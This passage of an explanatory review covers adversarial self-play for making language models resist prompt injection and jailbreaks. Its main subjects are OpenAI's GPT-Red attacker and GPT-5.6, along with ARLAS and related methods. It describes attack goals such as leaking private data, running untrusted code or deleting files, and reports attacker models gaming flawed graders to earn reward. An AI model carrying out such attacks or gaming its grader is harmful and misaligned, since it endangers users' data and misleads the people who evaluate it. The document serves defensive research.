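Other methods separate the roles differently. According to La Malfa and colleagues, *MAGIC* (2026) trains all the weights of separate attacker and defender models to avoid conflicts between their updates. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third role, an evaluator, to stabilise training. An evaluator that learns could correct its own mistakes after the players begin to exploit them, but it could also pick up new ones.

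Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft alternate between training the attacker for ten steps against a frozen defender and training the defender for ten steps against a frozen attacker, so each model briefly faces a fixed adversary. Switching after every step instead made little measurable difference. The average success rate rose from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 22.9% on WildJailbreak, well within the variation between runs.

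They also trained the attacker alone before introducing the defender. Without this head start, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Removing the head start raised WildJailbreak's average success rate to 32.1%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 16.9 points, so this is weak evidence.

With separate models, the attacker can also be larger than the defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7B attacker with a 14B one, the attack success rate against the same 7B defender fell from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. But the defender also answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

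Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defenders with AdvGame's published results, but the original Qwen model scored differently in the two sets of tests. They measured a WildJailbreak success rate of 85.9% for it, and Paulus and colleagues measured 69.6%. On XSTest, the original model answered 95.6% of harmless requests in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test and 82.4% in AdvGame's, and neither method changed that by much more than a point. They report that their defenders answer more of these requests than AdvGame's, with 95.6% for the one trained with the 7B attacker against 81.2%, but most of that gap was already there before training.

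In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attackers settled on a few ways of disguising requests, even though the defender was learning too. Making the choice of individual words more random did not solve this. The researchers suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains why DAN prompts still succeeded about a quarter of the time. They suggest rewarding the attacker for using new strategies, or training it against a varied pool of defenders.

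## GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a production model

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model that searches for prompt injections, against the kind of varied defender pool that Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. *GPT-Red*, a July 2026 paper, reports that this training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then trained its next production model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks.

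### What the attacker may change

The prompt injections discussed so far are *indirect*, because the attacker plants them in material that the model reads. OpenAI also uses "prompt injection" for *direct* injections, in which users try to override rules set by a product's developer. In both cases, the right response depends on where an instruction came from. OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs.

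GPT-Red's goals in training included making a defender leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete files. In each attempt at an indirect injection, it could alter either one tool result, such as a single search result, or a few unprotected files. It could not alter protected files, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions. GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message and the original text where its attack would go.

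GPT-Red could also test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a trial, it sometimes saw everything the defender had done, and often the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words, which is more than most outsiders could see. When OpenAI gave such trials to an attacker with no special training, it did better by revising an attack step by step than by making the same number of independent attempts.

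### The training loop

Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task for the defender, with a conversation and a set of files, and picks which defender will do it.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
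5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Programs or judge models check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task as well as resist the attack, so it can't score well by abandoning every task that looks suspicious. The two rewards are usually not exact opposites, because an attack can fail but still distract the defender from its task, in which case neither side succeeds. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the no-regret guarantees don't cover it.

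### Stopping the attacker from cheating

An attacker can sometimes earn its reward without finding a real weakness. It might change parts of the defender's environment that an outsider could not access, or write the harmful material itself and ask the defender only to translate it.

OpenAI tries to block these shortcuts with checks. The attack must stay in its assigned place, and in some tasks it must match the format of a real tool result or stay under a length limit. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user's task requires. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content or don't resemble a plausible conversation.

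The checks did not remove every shortcut. Some attackers specialised in requests that exploited ambiguous rules or flaws in the grading program, which the *GPT-Red* paper calls common tricks. A defender that trains on such cases may learn the grader's quirks instead of becoming more secure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of the direct-injection tests whose grading is less ambiguous and harder to exploit.

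### Learning attackers and frozen attackers

OpenAI studied the effect of self-play in smaller, controlled runs on direct injections. The attacker started from an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender from a smaller GPT-5 model. OpenAI compared three opponents for the defender: a frozen language model that wrote attacks, a frozen model that could also try out drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play.

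The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. During that run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to block one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another.

This supports self-play over training against a fixed attacker, but it doesn't show how much the attacker's continued learning contributed. The learning attacker may simply have been better at writing attacks, because it had been trained to write them and the frozen ones had only instructions. A fairer control would be an attacker that was trained and then frozen. That comparison matters because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from an attacker whose own training had ended, as explained below.

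The held-out tests may also have favoured self-play. OpenAI's direct-injection benchmarks consist of six collections of attacks. Five were produced by its own automated attackers, and only one came from outside, from an online game called Tensor Trust. Most of the automated attackers had been trained, so their attacks probably resembled what the self-play defender had practised on.

The attacker also seems to have gained general skill in self-play. Almost every later version did better than the earlier ones against all saved versions of the defender, so the attacker was not just cycling through old strategies. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it became strong mainly against the defender used in training and did worse against others. It was also more likely to collapse onto a few strategies, like the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender. The *GPT-Red* paper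 reports these attacker-only results without showing the data.

### One defender or nine

In OpenAI's early experiments, self-play against a single learning defender often ended with the attacker using one narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weaknesses. AlphaStar's league had used a varied pool of players for a similar purpose.

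In one demonstration, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. Many failed, and OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. The defenders were not learning, so a varied set of fixed opponents can evidently produce some of the variety that people credit to self-play.

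Differences in strength could also explain part of the result. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a public red-teaming competition and found that attacks developed against robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, while attacks developed against weaker models were not especially likely to work on robust ones. An attack that beats a weak defender may therefore fail on a strong one even if it wasn't tailored to the weak one. An attack that beats a strong defender but fails on a weak one is better evidence of tailoring.

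### A pool of past attackers

GPT-Red uses a pool of defenders to keep the attacker from overfitting. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the defender with a pool of attackers. In its method, ARLAS, an agent carries out tasks on simulated web pages while a second model plants instructions meant to make the agent leak the user's details, such as a password.

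In each episode, the agent faces an attacker drawn at random from all saved versions. If the agent forgets how to resist an old attack, it will soon lose to that attack again. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it gains nothing from attacks that work only on older ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game, but both players lose a point when the agent fails its task without leaking anything.

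They trained several agents from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, and tested each against attackers from four sources, including ARLAS. The table shows how often the agents leaked information.

| How the agent trained | Average over four attackers | Against the ARLAS attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19% | 55% |
| On web tasks without attacks | 19% | 48% |
| Against a frozen attacker that revises failed attacks | 15% | 39% |
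| Against the latest version of a learning attacker | 15% | 41% |
| Against all versions of a learning attacker (ARLAS) | 12% | 34% |

Training against only the latest version of a learning attacker was no better than training against the frozen one. The agent did better only when it also faced past attackers, and the advantage was modest. The figures in the last column are averages over three runs, with standard errors of at most two points.

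The pool had a much larger effect on the attacker. Against the original Gemma model, the ARLAS attacker succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 11% for an attacker trained without the pool. An agent that retains its old defences probably forces its attacker to find better attacks.

Even so, the attacker improved faster than the agent. When Wang and colleagues tested each agent against the attacker from the same stage of training, the leak rate rose from 2% at the start to 37% at the end. They ran the same experiment with Qwen3-14B, which was harder to attack from the beginning. The final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the original Qwen model and 17% against the trained one, so training did not help.

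ARLAS reduced the success of outside attacks only slightly. On AgentDojo, the test of office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used, it lowered the attack success rate from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. The Gemma agents trained without the pool (6.6%) or against the frozen attacker (6.5%) did slightly worse than the original model.

### Which models learned together

OpenAI's published descriptions of GPT-Red cover several kinds of training, and only some of them involved two models learning at once.

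| Stage | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled self-play | Learning | Learning |
| Run with nine defenders | Learning | Frozen |
| Main training of GPT-Red | Learning | A pool that includes past models up to GPT-5.5 |
| Training of GPT-5.6 | Finished | Learning |

The paper describes the defenders in the main training run in two ways. In the abstract, they are a population that trained simultaneously with GPT-Red, while in the section on the run, they are a suite of past models. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI started from copies of past models and kept training them. But the second would also fit frozen defenders, so it's unclear how many of them were adapting.

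The last stage is clearer. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6, so its weights never changed in response to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against a fixed adversary, although one that had become strong by training against other models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private.

Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other more slowly, from one release to the next. OpenAI had used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red to train production models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against models including GPT-5.5. The two sides therefore take turns, as in the nine rounds with KataGo, but each round lasts as long as the development of a new model.

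This arrangement could still produce a robust model. Paulus and colleagues found that a frozen attacker provided most of AdvGame's improvement on stored tests, and GPT-Red is much more capable than that attacker was. But if GPT-5.6 learned to block only the attack methods GPT-Red used most, GPT-Red could not develop new ones in response until its next round of training.

### How GPT-5.6 did against GPT-Red

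GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI recreated a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, in which 464 people had submitted more than 272,000 attacks. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Part of its lead came from being able to try out drafts. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had to write a single attack, and did much better when it could try out drafts too.

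Most of the tests of GPT-5.6 use attacks from GPT-Red or a related attacker:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, new datasets and a new domain | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Recreated contest | GPT-Red, with trial runs | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | An attacker that OpenAI trained for this | Resisted 95.9% |
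| Attacks from the 2025 contest | People | Resisted all |

For the first row, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each domain (web search, for example) out of training, along with all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. These are hard tests of whether robustness carries over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but the training and test attacks came from the same source. Except in the strongest case, a substantial share of attacks still succeeded, although OpenAI notes that errors in labels and scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

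The recreated contest gives a much lower figure, 3.77%, partly because OpenAI counts the share of individual attempts that succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports this figure for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The Decoder points out that a sizeable number of attacks would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 18 for an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards that protect its products, so real attackers should have a harder time.

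GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models are several releases apart and differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the entire improvement to GPT-Red. But the improvement shows that training can nearly eliminate a specific weakness that automated attackers have found.

The human-written attacks are more independent of GPT-Red, but they are a stored set from a contest held before GPT-5.6 existed. Stored tests also stop being informative once models do well on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 already resisted every known attack in a test with connected services such as email, so the test could not show any improvement in GPT-5.6.

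OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities, and it attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to over-refusal.

The improvement did not extend to jailbreaks spread over several messages, against which GPT-5.6 Sol performed about the same as GPT-5.5. This is unsurprising, since GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, attacks over several messages, and attacks that use images, as the *GPT-Red* paper acknowledges. Self-RedTeam's defender, which had trained only on single messages, also gained little against attacks spread over several messages.

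### Tests with other attackers

GPT-Red's success rate measures how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that supplied its training data. An independent attacker may use methods that GPT-Red never learned, and OpenAI accepts that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

Outside results suggest that the improvement was smaller than OpenAI's own tests imply. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, for a benchmark of indirect injections. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-Red's success rate had fallen with each release. On the same benchmark, the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 was 2.0%.

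The benchmark also ranked the GPT-5.6 models differently than GPT-Red did. In OpenAI's test, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded slightly less often against the two smaller models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against Sol. In the benchmark figures that Schneier on Security quotes, both smaller models were less robust than Sol. A developer who used GPT-Red's results to choose the safest of the three would have picked a model that did worse than Sol on the other benchmark.

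Anthropic has an interest in how its competitors score. The comparison shows only that the latest round of this training made little difference against one set of outside attacks. It doesn't show that this kind of training is useless, because GPT-5.5 had also been trained against a predecessor of GPT-Red.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a Gray Swan test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Sol had resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest, so the 27.0% rate on newer attacks suggests that the 2025 set had become too easy.

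Both kinds of test show progress from Sol to Astra, but the gain is larger when GPT-Red is the attacker:

| Attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 94% |
| GPT-Red, within 15 attempts (estimate) | 44% | 3% | 93% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |

The middle row is only a rough guide because it converts GPT-Red's results by assuming that attempts are independent. On that assumption, GPT-Red was more dangerous than Gray Swan's collection against Sol but less dangerous against Astra. We would expect this pattern if a defender's resistance to its training attacker improves faster than its resistance to others. However, the two tests used different scenarios, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so other explanations are possible.

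OpenAI has begun to use held-out attackers in its jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that had generated no training data. A separate test used attackers that adapt over several messages and differ considerably from those in training. Astra improved on earlier models in that test too, which is better evidence of general robustness than a low success rate for GPT-Red.

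Gray Swan's attacks are a stored set that predates Astra's release, so they may understate what an attacker could achieve by studying the model. KataGo's repaired versions also beat their old adversaries, but then lost to retrained ones. *SecPO* (2026) reports the highest success rate among three adaptive attacks, which was 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% against its own model. Nasr and colleagues had also broken Meta-SecAlign. Taking the highest rate, like keeping the best of several exploiters, comes closer to a defender's worst case than GPT-Red's average success rate does.
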